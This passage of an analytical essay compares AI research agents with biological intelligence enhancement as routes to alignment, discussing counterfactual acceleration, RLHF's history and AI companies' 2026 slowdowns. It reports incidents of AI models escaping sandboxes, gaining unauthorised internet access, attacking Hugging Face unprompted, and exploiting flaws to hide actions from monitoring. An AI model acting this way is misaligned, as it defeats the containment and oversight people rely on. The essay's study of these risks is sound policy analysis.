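In *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan*, Jeffrey Ladish took Leike to be saying that the assistant might well speed up AI progress more than alignment, but that this was fine because it would happen anyway. Ladish agreed that if such assistants already existed, people might as well use them for alignment, but he complained that Leike never explained why the outcome would be fine. To be consistent, Ladish thought, Leike must expect either that aligning a system would add very little to the work of building it, or that OpenAI would have a large lead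 and enough discipline not to build AGI until it knew how to align it. Ladish found this surprisingly optimistic.

Ladish's rejoinder doesn't successfully defend premise (3). Leike was arguing that his project would not make things worse, and that could be true even if things were going to turn out badly. But the rejoinder does show that the built-anyway reply establishes little. If companies are going to automate capabilities research whatever alignment researchers do, alignment research has to keep up with a field that is getting faster, and Leike's plan could fail even if it doesn't make things worse.

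### Counting the time, not the whole advance

Most advances would have happened eventually, so whether one "would have happened anyway" is rarely a yes-or-no question. The useful measure of a project's harm is how much sooner dangerous systems arrive because of it. If they would arrive at date *T* without the project and at an earlier date *T*′ with it, the harm is *T* − *T*′, however impressive the project's results are.

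Suppose an alignment group finishes a research agent in January 2028, two months before a company would have. Dangerous systems may then arrive less than two months early, for instance if the next step has to wait for a data centre that nobody can finish sooner. They may arrive more than two months early if the agent's success persuades investors and rivals to spend more. Either way, the group has not caused everything that people will do with such agents.

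Paul Christiano, who led the OpenAI team that Leike later took over, relied on this principle when he defended his own research in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). A commenter argued that if other people would have done the work anyway, it had achieved nothing, and if they wouldn't have, it had done harm by advancing capabilities. Christiano replied that doing something sooner or differently matters, and that this is the main effect work has in most of science and engineering. He added that any harm had to be weighed against the benefit.

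The same principle limits the benefits a group can claim for its agent. If the agent arrives two months earlier than it otherwise would have, alignment researchers gain only two months of its help. A group can't count all of its agent's benefits while dismissing the harms because someone else would have built it. But it can claim the benefits of anything it does differently, such as giving safety researchers access that a company would have refused.

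### One developer or all of them

In a hypothetical case, four companies would each finish an agent able to automate most AI research, the first in January 2028 and the others in March, June and September. We assume for now that none of them reacts to what the others do.

| Who stops | When the first agent arrives | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | January | None |
| Only the second, third or fourth company | January | None |
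| Only the leader | March | 2 months |
| The first two | June | 5 months |
| All four | Whenever another developer manages it | Possibly years |

The leading company would delay such agents by two months if it stopped alone, and the other three would not delay them at all. If all four stopped, the delay could be years. Each company can truthfully defend continuing by saying that stopping alone would change little or nothing, but that defence depends on the others carrying on, so it fails once the companies are able to decide together.

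An outside researcher who uses a released model is in the easiest position, since she builds no new model. She adds to the developer's revenue, but very little. The nine-agent experiment by Wen and colleagues cost about $18,000. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Anthropic raised $81.3 billion, about 4.5 million times as much, when it listed its shares in November 2026.

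A safety team that trains its own agent doesn't advance capabilities if the agent is weaker than existing ones, unless the team publishes methods that others lack. If its agent is the best, it advances capabilities by the time others would have taken to match it. Christiano expects safety research to contribute only a small part of total capabilities progress, because safety researchers are few, they aren't trying to speed anything up, and each extra person adds less in a crowded field. But he accepts that particular cases could be exceptions. A reliable way to stop agents from faking their results might be one, because every company wants it.

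The length of a leading developer's lead gives a first estimate of how long such agents would be delayed if it stopped. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports Amodei's view that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, and that Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind American ones. If one leader stopped and its rivals carried on as before, they would reach the same point within months.

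However, real companies react to one another. The rivals whose existence seems to excuse the leader may be moving faster because of it, so the leader's effect is probably larger than its lead suggests. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has long argued that a careful company can lead others to adopt safer practices, and that it does this best when it is ahead. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic's racing leads others to race towards superintelligence as well, which does more harm than good if the safety practices they also copy are inadequate.

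Anthropic's policy is an example of this reasoning. The company had promised to stop training if its models passed a certain threshold and it could not be sure they would be safe, but it dropped the pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". OpenAI or Google could make the same argument about Anthropic, and all three could be right.

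If all developers held off together, nobody would be left to build the agent. How much time this would gain depends on which developers take part. By Amodei's figures, if only American companies stopped, Chinese developers would reach the present American level in six to twelve months. Going further would be harder because they would have no leader to follow. Zvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei estimates, especially when judged by whether China would then push the frontier much further.

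### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The best-documented precedent is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People choose the better of two answers from a model, and developers train a second model to predict those choices. They then train the first model to produce answers that the second one scores highly. Christiano first wrote about the approach in 2015 and worked on it at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. He saw it as a basic step towards solving the harder problem of supervising AI when people can't easily judge its answers. Companies then adopted it for commercial chatbots. OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022, and the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023.

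Critics of RLHF see it as an example of alignment research that ended up advancing capabilities. *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF* describes a "capabilities capture", in which RLHF was meant to be a stepping stone to more robust techniques, but its effects on capabilities became more prominent than its effects on safety.

Christiano thought the early work on RLHF had done more good than harm. Researchers could not test their predictions about how human feedback would fail until someone had made it work, and more ambitious oversight methods need the same technical components. On the harm, he argued that RLHF added little to companies' revenue at the time, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He also argued that as RLHF came to matter more, it became more certain that someone else would develop it.

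Christiano also argued that faster progress later would cancel out part of any delay. Without RLHF, people would have underestimated what language models could do, and progress would have been faster and more abrupt once they found out. He would rather see powerful AI arrive when a training run costs $10 billion than when it costs $1 billion, because a developer that starts from low spending can increase it very quickly. A commenter replied that it would be better still if everyone decided not to rush once they found out. Christiano assumes the later rush would happen, which is reasonable for one researcher making a decision, but not for all developers deciding together.

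He estimated, in what he called a wild guess, that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent in those years and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. The figures are consistent, since 0.3% of three years is a little over three days. He put himself among the hundred people who had most accelerated AI in that period, but not among the top ten.

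Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed strongly in the comments. He thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, the model OpenAI had released in 2020. He estimated that the race ChatGPT had set off between Google and Microsoft brought roughly $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. Christiano answered that people had not noticed how much language models had improved until a free, convenient chat program made it obvious. He thought they would have noticed anyway by the release of GPT-4 at the latest.

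The disagreement shrank once they compared definitions. Habryka was counting all investment in AI, which he put at $200–500 billion for 2023, so $10 billion was an increase of 2–5%. Christiano was willing to accept that, and they turned it into time:

| What brought powerful AI forward | Whose estimate | By how much |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's work at OpenAI, 2017–2020 | Christiano | A few days |
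| 2–5% more investment in AI | Christiano | 1–2 weeks, or less than 1 if it lasted only a year |
| The release of ChatGPT | Christiano | 1–4 weeks |
| ChatGPT's effect on investment and competition | Habryka | 8–16 weeks |

Habryka's figure is higher mainly because he thought the new money would go more directly into building AGI than most AI investment does, and because he gave some weight to a much larger effect on the race. He credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, so his estimate for RLHF alone would be at least four to eight weeks. This is still short compared with the years people often have in mind when they say alignment research gave the industry its chatbots. Habryka worried at least as much about the number of companies entering the race, which could make regulation harder and may not be captured by an estimate in weeks.

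They also disagreed about what would have replaced RLHF. Christiano thought ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it to imitate good conversations. In February 2023, Microsoft launched a chatbot, known as Sydney, that became notorious for threatening and insulting users. Gwern guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and Habryka argued that the result was not a viable product, so RLHF had mattered a great deal. Another commenter thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly, since Sydney often repeated itself, for example, and older models without RLHF did not. Sydney is weak evidence either way, because the claim about its training was a guess.

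Christiano thought that John Schulman, whose team at OpenAI he believed had built ChatGPT, would have arrived at RLHF or something equally good. Habryka answered that Schulman cared about safety too, and might not have done the work if others had argued that it was dangerous. Habryka's best point was that evidence that "someone else would have done it" should come from organizations that Christiano and his colleagues had not influenced. Apart from Anthropic, which many former OpenAI staff had joined, he knew of no other lab focused on capabilities that had an RLHF team. A group that claims its research agent would exist anyway should likewise point to developers who are not following its lead.

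Christiano conceded that he could have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on methods suited to smaller models, since most of the follow-up work had not gone well with GPT-3 and began to work only with later models. He had expected methods such as debate between AI systems to become interesting with models about a hundred times smaller than they turned out to need. He also thought the better argument against researchers like him concerned their role in training language models at all, rather than RLHF. That argument applies directly to building AI research assistants, where the general model is again the larger part of the capabilities advance.

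The argument that the technology would be built anyway is, in one respect, stronger for research agents than for RLHF. Christiano's team worked on RLHF before it had much commercial value, when few others were interested. Companies are already spending heavily on agents that can do AI research, so it is far easier to find developers who would build them for their own reasons. An alignment group is therefore likely to speed up the development of such agents less than the RLHF researchers sped up that of their method, unless it solves a problem that the companies have neglected.

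### Why the companies keep building

By late 2026, companies had a strong commercial reason to build better agents. Programming agents already accounted for much of the revenue growth that Todd describes, and UA.News reported that Anthropic's share sale was the largest in history. Investors who had just paid that much expected the company to keep improving its products.

Governments had done little to slow development. In September 2026 the Associated Press reported that President Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI. That month, leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), the United States had no new law and no real enforcement by the end of November. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, dismissed Amodei's proposals for legislation as regulatory capture, meaning rules that large companies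 can afford to follow but start-ups cannot.

Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and people can build it safely. Zvi asks whether Amodei would support an indefinite pause if it included everyone. The answer matters for premise (3) because it would show whether Amodei's real reason for building AI is that others will build it anyway, which a universal pause would prevent, or that he thinks it is worth building.

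### The slowdowns of 2026

Other events of 2026 show that companies can slow down when they have reason to. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment where developers test models. In September, another OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company again suspended training of its most capable models.

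That second pause lasted eleven days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments, and they found previously unknown flaws in the software. The company fixed the flaws, tightened its restrictions on internet access and resumed training on 1 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood Research had found further weaknesses in a review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

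Reuters also reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not reliably stay within its limits in internal tests. This is weaker evidence against inevitability than a training pause, because an unreleased model still exists and its owner could use it for research once confident of controlling it.

The companies' public position changed too. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published on 12 September, argued that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models. Two things had convinced him. Progress had become drastically faster since about the summer because AI was getting better at building its successors. And in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face without being asked to, which he thought could have been catastrophic had the agents been more capable.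 He proposed outside evaluators working inside each company, limits agreed between companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

Amodei thought slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. Today's models are worth studying, and he believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it on alignment. Christiano and Habryka both thought RLHF had shortened timelines by far less than that, though a year or two would still be short for a biological route that depends on children growing up.

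On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model acquires most of its general ability. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that it was meant to give the company time to improve security and alignment. The company could extend the delay. Smaller research projects are continuing, and UA.News reports that Amodei expects them to make up some but by no means all of the lost time.

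Six weeks is a substantial delay for Anthropic, whose closest rivals are only a few months behind. But the pause will delay the arrival of dangerous systems only if Anthropic would have been ahead, or if its rivals slow down too. If OpenAI trains a comparable model in the meantime, the pause may change which company builds such a system first without changing the date much.

Both companies now want rules that would bind everyone. OpenAI co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far an AI system may exceed human intelligence. Each company would have to prove its safeguards before crossing the next threshold. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei thinks self-regulation is not enough, because a single company that ignored the rules could endanger the public. He wants regulators to be able to block training runs as well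 as releases.

None of these companies has said that it will stop building research agents. The pauses were short and were meant to make it safe to continue. On present evidence, the built-anyway reply is right that better agents are coming, and premise (3) is false for most alignment groups that might build one. But when those agents arrive depends on decisions by a handful of companies and governments, and premise (3) is much closer to true of those decisions when they are made jointly.

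### Whether companies would use the agents for alignment

The argument that such agents will be built anyway reassures alignment researchers only if the agents, once built, do alignment research. Safety plans from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and several individual researchers include a stage at which AI of roughly human ability works on aligning its successors. Michael Dickens, who writes about AI safety, doubts that the companies will spend their resources this way when the time comes.

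Dickens doubts that AI companies will have most of their human-level AI systems work on alignment, because they already employ many human researchers and assign most of them to capabilities. If it makes sense to have most of those systems work on alignment, it should make sense to have most of the staff do so now. The companies say they must keep advancing in order to compete. Dickens expects them to say the same once they have human-level AI, since the second-placed company will be at most a few months behind.

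A company could answer that its priorities would change once AI reached human level, because such AI would be close to dangerous and present models are far from it. Dickens would find this easier to believe if companies were already less reckless. Events in 2026 partly support both views. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities teams to alignment, security and related work, and Mathur reports that it is moving more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders. But in the sample week in July for which Anthropic published figures, safety received only about 12% of the computing power spent on AI-driven research.

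A commenter on Dickens's essay argued that spending a small share of resources on alignment might be enough. If a company spends 5% of its resources on alignment now and keeps to 5% when agents do the work, alignment research will speed up along with everything else. It might even speed up more than capabilities research, if a shortage of computing power holds capabilities back more. The commenter still thought that any increase in alignment's share would raise the chance of success, and that pausing at that stage for even a few years to work on safety would help enormously.

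Alignment researchers outside the companies can decide how to use any agent they can buy, whatever the companies do with their own. But they may not be able to buy the best ones. According to Ya Libnan, many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believe that their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models. If the companies agree and withhold these models, only the organizations whose priorities Dickens distrusts will have the most useful agents.

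One of Amodei's legislative proposals would address part of this problem. A company that developed a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Diario TI reports that safety work would be exempt, so alignment and security would be the main AI research the company could assign to its best agents during the wait. Until Congress passes such a law, companies decide for themselves whether to wait, and Amodei describes Anthropic's own measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

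## Whether biological enhancement is free of the same cost

Premise (4) of the objection is that biological enhancement does not inherently advance AI capabilities. Selecting an embryo, for example, does not require training a stronger AI system. But some ways of enhancing people involve close study of how the brain computes, and AI developers could use the findings. Enhanced people might also speed up AI research once they grow up, a downstream effect that the premise leaves out.

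### Embryo selection and gene editing

Embryo selection relies on a polygenic score, which predicts a trait from DNA. Geneticists compare the genomes of many people with their results on intelligence tests and estimate how much each genetic variant goes with a higher or lower result. For each embryo, they then calculate

score = Σ *β*ⱼ*x*ⱼ

where *x*ⱼ is the number of copies of variant *j* (0, 1 or 2) and *β*ⱼ is the estimated effect of one copy. The parents choose an embryo with a high score. Statisticians were using weighted sums like this long before computers existed, so an AI developer would learn almost nothing from them.

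The stronger methods that Benson-Tilsen favours need advances in stem cell biology, such as making many genetic edits without damaging the cell. If a laboratory perfected these methods but never used or shared them, no AI system would gain a new capability. The same is true of editing genes in an adult's brain cells or transplanting neurons.

Biological enhancement could still advance AI capabilities if the biologists relied on AI. If Anyone Builds It suggests that carefully targeted AI for biotechnology might speed up the work. A model trained only on DNA, to predict what an edit will do, can't write code or plan machine learning experiments, so building it adds little to capabilities, though a better way to train a model on very long DNA sequences might also work on long documents. Biologists who use an existing general research agent don't directly advance capabilities, but if they train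 a better one, they advance capabilities as much as an alignment group that does so.

For embryo selection and gene editing, then, premise (4) is very nearly true.

### Brain emulation and technology coupling

A brain emulation is a computer simulation of a particular person's scanned brain. A finished emulation would itself be an artificial system that could do research, and its owner could copy it. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, cites an estimate by the economist Robin Hanson that emulations might think about 1,000 times faster than people. Building one would therefore be a large capabilities advance, even if its owner kept it locked away.

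Researchers might also advance AI long before they finished an emulation. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) uses the term "technology coupling" for cases where developing one technology tends to lead to another. His example is brain emulation and neuromorphic AI, which borrows some features of the brain without copying any particular person. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, explains that people who try to build an emulation may get neuromorphic AI instead. An emulation needs an enormous amount of accurate detail, while an AI developer may need only a few useful principles. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom predicted that emulation research would probably lead to neuromorphic AI before it produced even a crude, distorted copy of a human mind.

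The coupling worries him because he considers neuromorphic AI the most dangerous kind. Eth explains that such AI would be messier than AI that programmers design from scratch, and so harder to align with values that people choose. It would also be too unlike a person to inherit human values such as compassion, which an emulation might inherit.

Eth thinks researchers could favour emulation over neuromorphic AI by choosing which technologies to develop. Emulation needs less conceptual understanding of the brain than neuromorphic AI does, but more detail and computing power. Much of the brain's processing happens inside its cells and at the junctions between them, so Eth argues emulation probably requires probes small enough to record activity there. Better probes would therefore help emulation most, although he acknowledges they would also help the rest of neuroscience.

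Eth supports speeding up emulation only if doing so makes emulation more likely to arrive first without doing the same for neuromorphic AI. Suppose the chances of arriving first are 80% for conventional AI, 10% for neuromorphic AI and 10% for emulation. A research programme that changed them to 60%, 25% and 15% would not meet Eth's condition, because it would make neuromorphic AI more likely to arrive first as well as emulation. These numbers are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones.

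Even if a programme passed the test, Eth and Bostrom would disagree about its value. Eth thinks emulations of able and ethical people could help build more powerful AI safely. Bostrom is less sure, because people would have to survive the arrival of emulations and then of that AI.

The link between brain research and AI progress may matter less than it seemed to when Bostrom and Eth were writing. Companies have since built very capable systems by training large networks on text, mostly without new findings about the brain. But people learn many things from far fewer examples than language models need, and if neuroscientists discovered how, AI companies could train models with much less data and computing power.

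### Brain maps and brain-computer interfaces

Mapping the connections between neurons is less ambitious than emulating a brain. If neuroscientists made such a map and kept it secret, no AI system would become more capable. As with a new interpretability method, AI capabilities would advance only when someone used the map to design a better network. Neuroscientists would probably publish it despite this risk, because other researchers could use it to study disease. How much AI developers gained would depend on whether the map showed how the brain learns or only which cells connect to which.

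Brain-computer interfaces vary even more. Present implants let paralysed people type and use a mouse, and they reveal little about how anyone reasons. Making a healthy researcher much more able would require far more. *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, from If Anyone Builds It, points out that a screen already gets information into the brain quite well. To load knowledge or skills faster than a person can read, an interface would have to fit them to the person's existing thoughts and beliefs, and scientists are far from decoding the "data format" this would require. A footnote adds that a partial understanding of that format might inspire AI researchers before biologists could finish their work.

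Developing the interfaces that would most help alignment researchers would therefore also teach AI developers the most. This drawback is hard to classify because a laboratory could lock up the device, but its scientists would still know what they had learned about thought and might not keep it secret.

### What cleverer people would speed up

Benson-Tilsen works on human intelligence amplification (HIA) and thinks it would probably reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. He nevertheless tried to collect every plausible argument against it in *HIA and X-risk part 2* ("X-risk" means existential risk). He considers many of the arguments, as he presents them, false or misleading, though some give him real pause. He has in mind a large amplification of around 30 or 50 IQ points.

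He assumes that anyone could use it. Limiting enhancement to people of good character seems to him both impractical and ethically fraught, especially since companies already offer embryo screening to parents who want to reduce their children's risk of disease. If Anyone Builds It favors a more selective approach, in which the researchers are visibly altruistic to begin with, their intelligence increases slowly, and they work in a well-designed institution. These conditions would reduce the downstream cost, but nobody could impose them on a technology open to every parent.

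More capable people would speed up most research, especially where progress depends more on difficult ideas than on money or routine work. Benson-Tilsen divides capabilities research roughly into "Red" and "Blue". Red research applies ideas that already work at a huge scale, which requires large data centres that governments can detect and regulate. Blue research is the search for new ideas, often using only an ordinary computer, and regulators would struggle to detect or even define it. He expects enhancement to speed up Blue research more directly, so it would most help the capabilities research that governments can least control.

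Red research would benefit too, because companies could recruit enhanced people with money and status. Companies or governments might also rush to build AGI before an enhanced generation could replace or stop them. This rush could begin while the enhanced children were still at school.

Biological enhancement would probably speed up AI research more than regulation. Regulation depends on explaining the danger to the public, negotiating rules and giving people time to take the problem seriously. Nearly everyone involved would have been born too early for enhancement. If AI researchers got better at avoiding rules faster than officials got better at enforcing them, control might fail quite suddenly. Benson-Tilsen compares this to tax evasion and media piracy.

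These effects depend on how society responds to enhancement, which careers enhanced people choose, and other unknowns. Benson-Tilsen does not estimate how large the effects would be.

### Why alignment might gain less

Benson-Tilsen also argues that capabilities research benefits more from extra brainpower. Its researchers can try many ideas and soon see which ones work. They can combine a new training method with existing datasets and network designs, so one advance makes others easier. Many teams can also work at once without interfering with each other.

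Alignment ideas are more often constraints, or reasons why a whole class of solutions will fail. A newcomer has to understand these constraints to know where to look for a solution. Benson-Tilsen compares this to the P versus NP problem in computer science, where researchers have proved that several general strategies cannot work. He thinks alignment also depends more on patience, humility and a habit of looking for flaws in one's own ideas, traits that raising IQ might not improve.

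This describes conceptual work better than it describes experiments on measurable failures, like those Chen and colleagues' agents ran. Enhanced people could presumably do such experiments well too, but AI already helps more with these experiments than with any other part of alignment research.

He adds that capabilities research gains from extra people who are somewhat cleverer than average, while alignment mainly needs extra people who are exceptionally clever. This could favour alignment. Suppose enhancement adds 15 IQ points to every child's score in a group whose scores would otherwise be normally distributed with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15.

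| IQ | Share without enhancement | Share with enhancement | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 115 | 15.9% | 50% | About 3 times |
| Above 145 | 0.13% | 2.3% | About 17 times |

The exceptional group grows much faster proportionally, but enhancement moves about 34 of every hundred children above 115 and only about two above 145. A field that can use all 34 might still gain more.

Even if enhancement sped up alignment and capabilities research equally, alignment might not be solved in time. Suppose capabilities researchers are 20 years from building AGI and alignment researchers are 40 years from knowing how to align it. If enhancement doubled the speed of both, AGI would arrive in 10 years and the alignment solution in 20. AGI would still come first, and people would have ten fewer years to prepare. Benson-Tilsen uses this argument against enhancement, but it applies only to an unrestricted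 race. If governments were holding AGI back until alignment was solved, enhancement would shorten the delay needed from 20 years to 10.

### The reversal test and other replies

Benson-Tilsen's main arguments for enhancement are in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025). One applies the reversal test, which Bostrom and Ord devised in *The Reversal Test* (2006) to detect status quo bias. Someone who thinks raising some quantity would be bad should ask whether lowering it would be good. If both changes seem bad, they need a reason to believe that the present level is the best one.

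Applying the test, Benson-Tilsen argues that making people less intelligent would not reduce the risk from AI, and finds it implausible that present human intelligence is exactly the safest level. Benson-Tilsen concludes that making people more intelligent would probably reduce the risk.

He calls this a proof but admits it isn't really one. A critic could deny the first step, because less able people would take longer to invent AGI, or might never do so. This critic doesn't have the bias towards present levels of intelligence that the test is meant to expose. Another critic could accept the first step but argue that the present level is special, because institutions have had time to adapt to people as they are and a sudden change in ability could disrupt them before they adjusted. Benson-Tilsen presents this reply himself in part 2. Bostrom and Ord also accepted, in a passage that the LessWrong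 entry *Reversal test* quotes, that people can often meet the test's challenge. The test shifts the burden of proof but provides little information about the size of the downstream cost.

Benson-Tilsen next argues that good outcomes require more ideas than bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but a surgeon has to know where to cut, how deeply, and what to do afterwards. Likewise, it should take more understanding to build AGI that helps people than AGI that kills them. People who want to build any kind of AGI can also try repeatedly and learn from failures, whereas people who want to build a safe one may get only one chance with a system powerful enough to be dangerous. Those who want a safe one therefore have to rely more on theory, and he infers that extra brainpower would help them more than it would help the others.

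This may be a good argument about how much each side would benefit, but it doesn't show which would finish first. If capabilities research needs ten more difficult ideas and alignment needs a hundred, alignment will finish first only if its ideas arrive more than ten times as fast. Because alignment needs more ideas, unsafe AI is likely to come sooner unless something holds it back.

He also thinks enhancement would weaken the motive for building AGI. AGI's supporters promise cures, cheap energy and scientific discoveries. If millions of brilliant people were already providing these, the public would have less reason to accept AGI's risks. But the people who build AI also want revenue and power, and even with abundant human talent, a company would still want agents that cost far less than people. Most of enhancement's benefits would also come decades from now, too late to influence companies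 today.

The remaining hope is that more capable developers would understand the danger. Benson-Tilsen compares them to people who see the first thousand cases of an epidemic and immediately know what exponential growth will do. Even developers who didn't recognize the danger themselves would find it harder to continue if many people who were obviously smarter and better informed told them to stop. He acknowledges that very smart people can deceive themselves, but thinks this gets harder as a danger becomes more concrete.

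There is some reason to doubt this, since Amodei has warned at length about the dangers of AI and still considers stopping both infeasible and undesirable. If competition rather than ignorance keeps developers going, they need agreements more than insight. Enhanced people might also be better at negotiating agreements, but that would be a different argument for enhancement.

A reader of part 2 raised the related problem that strategic judgement may not improve much with intelligence. By the reader's first estimate, about 11 million people have an IQ above 145, yet hardly any of them work on the danger from AI. Other commenters thought the number was too high, and later estimates ranged from about one million to 7.5 million, but this hardly affects the point. Their absence from this work is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because hardly any of them build advanced AI either. It would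 be more useful to know how those who do work on AI divide between capabilities and safety, and whether the split changes with ability.

### An older warning about cognitive enhancement

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu warned in 2008 that making people cleverer could be dangerous unless they also became morally better. They defended the warning in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011), starting from the claim that it is much easier to harm people than to benefit them to the same extent. Most drivers could kill several people on any day by driving into a crowd, but few ever get the chance to save as many. The World Health Organization needed ten years to eradicate smallpox, which had killed 300 million people in the twentieth century. Persson and Savulescu think terrorists could kill as many much faster by releasing a modified virus in major airports.

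Science gives more people the power to destroy life on Earth, and cleverer people would advance science faster. Persson and Savulescu include AI among the technologies that people could use this way. They want research into biological means of strengthening altruism and the sense of justice. They concentrate on people who intend harm, but accept that incompetence and negligence are dangerous too. Incompetence and negligence matter more for AGI, since a developer could cause a catastrophe without wanting to hurt anyone.

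They start from almost the same premise as Benson-Tilsen, but he concludes that people need more brainpower, while they conclude that more brainpower adds to the danger. Which conclusion is better depends on whether lack of ability is the only thing preventing the harm. Many states already know how to make nuclear weapons, so more intelligence might improve arms control more than it improves the weapons. But nobody yet knows how to build an AGI able to kill everyone, and smarter researchers could find out how.

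John Harris took Persson and Savulescu to be calling for a halt to cognitive enhancement until moral enhancement was ready, and objected in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010) that much of moral enhancement must consist of cognitive enhancement. Persson and Savulescu deny wanting such a halt. In their 2008 paper they claimed only that faster science is worse "in one respect". In a later paper they went further, speculating that technological progress, by giving people the means to end all worthwhile life on Earth, has been for the worse overall as long as people can't handle those means responsibly. They still want science to continue, with some of it going towards moral enhancement. Gordon and Ragonese argue in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* that holding back cognitive enhancement would also hold back moral enhancement.

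The science journalist Ronald Bailey offers historical evidence against the warning in Oxford Martin School's *Too Smart for Our Own Good*. Americans gained about 22 IQ points between 1932 and 2002, while deaths in war fell worldwide from about the middle of the century. England's murder rate dropped from 24 per 100,000 people in 1300 to 0.6. But many other things changed over those periods, and a falling murder rate is weak evidence about the chance of a single disaster that kills everyone, which is the kind of downstream harm at issue with enhancement.

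### Waiting for the children to grow up

Genetic enhancement before birth can't produce a researcher until the child grows up. A reader of *New cause area*, a 2026 post in which Benson-Tilsen asks for more work on enhancement, says this takes 20 to 25 years. An exceptional teenager might begin to contribute at about 15.

Scientists also have to finish developing the methods. Replying to comments on part 2, Benson-Tilsen guessed that with $200 million to $1 billion they could have a strong technique within five to ten years, so the whole route might take about 20 to 35 years. A commenter guessed nearer 50, because doctors would want to see one lightly modified generation reach adulthood before attempting large changes. Enhancing adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up. Benson-Tilsen says brain implants or signalling molecules could in theory be much faster, but nobody has shown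 that any such method makes a healthy adult much smarter.

The delay postpones most of the harm along with the benefit. Enhanced people can't speed up capabilities research in 2030 if they haven't been born. If companies build AGI in the meantime, the enhancement will have neither helped nor harmed alignment much, apart from any effect on competitors trying to build AGI first.

### A halt first

Yudkowsky and Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), recommend human enhancement, but only after the AI companies have been shut down and governments have stopped the development of more powerful AI. If Anyone Builds It states that even researchers cleverer than Einstein would probably fail to align a superintelligence under the pressure of a race, though a large number of them might succeed if they had many years or decades.

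Such a halt would have to last far longer than the companies' pauses of 2026. Children born after it began would need it to last until they had grown up and finished their research.

A halt would also change the downstream risk. Governments could enforce it most easily against Red research's large training runs, but Blue research, which Benson-Tilsen expects enhancement to speed up most, might continue. The danger would depend on whether new ideas could make AGI possible without a large data centre. If they could, the halt would become harder to maintain just as the enhanced generation began work.

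The condition also affects the comparison with AI assistance, because a successful halt would stop companies from building better research agents, and an alignment group could then no longer argue that someone else would build them anyway. The biological route therefore looks best if premise (3) is true. In late 2026, when companies are still building these agents, it does almost nothing in itself to advance AI capabilities, but it may come too late.

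The two routes differ in how far people could undo them. A company can delete a research agent, but it can't recall stolen copies or make its engineers forget how they built it. Nobody can reverse the genetic changes a child was born with, and she may pass them on to her own children. But people can't copy her as they can copy software, and because generations arrive slowly, society has time to notice problems and stop offering the procedure.

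| | AI-assistance route | Biological route |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in cost | Large if a group trains a better agent than any that exists, close to none if it uses an existing one | Close to none for embryo selection and gene editing, uncertain for advanced brain interfaces, large for brain emulation |
| Downstream cost | Potentially very large and immediate, but a group can limit it by controlling access | Potentially large, mostly delayed by decades, and hard to control if enhancement is open to everyone |
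| Delay | None for bounded tasks that agents already do, unknown for the rest | Some 15 to 25 years after birth, plus the time to develop the methods |
| Reversibility | The owner can delete the agent, but copies and knowledge may survive | Irreversible for each person, though society can stop enhancing new children |

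## How large the gain to alignment must be to repay the cost

An alignment group could reasonably accept that building an agent advances capabilities if the agent sped up alignment enough. A simple model, with purely illustrative numbers, can show how large that speedup must be. The same model can be used to assess the biological route, which advances capabilities very little but involves a long delay.

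### A race between two dates

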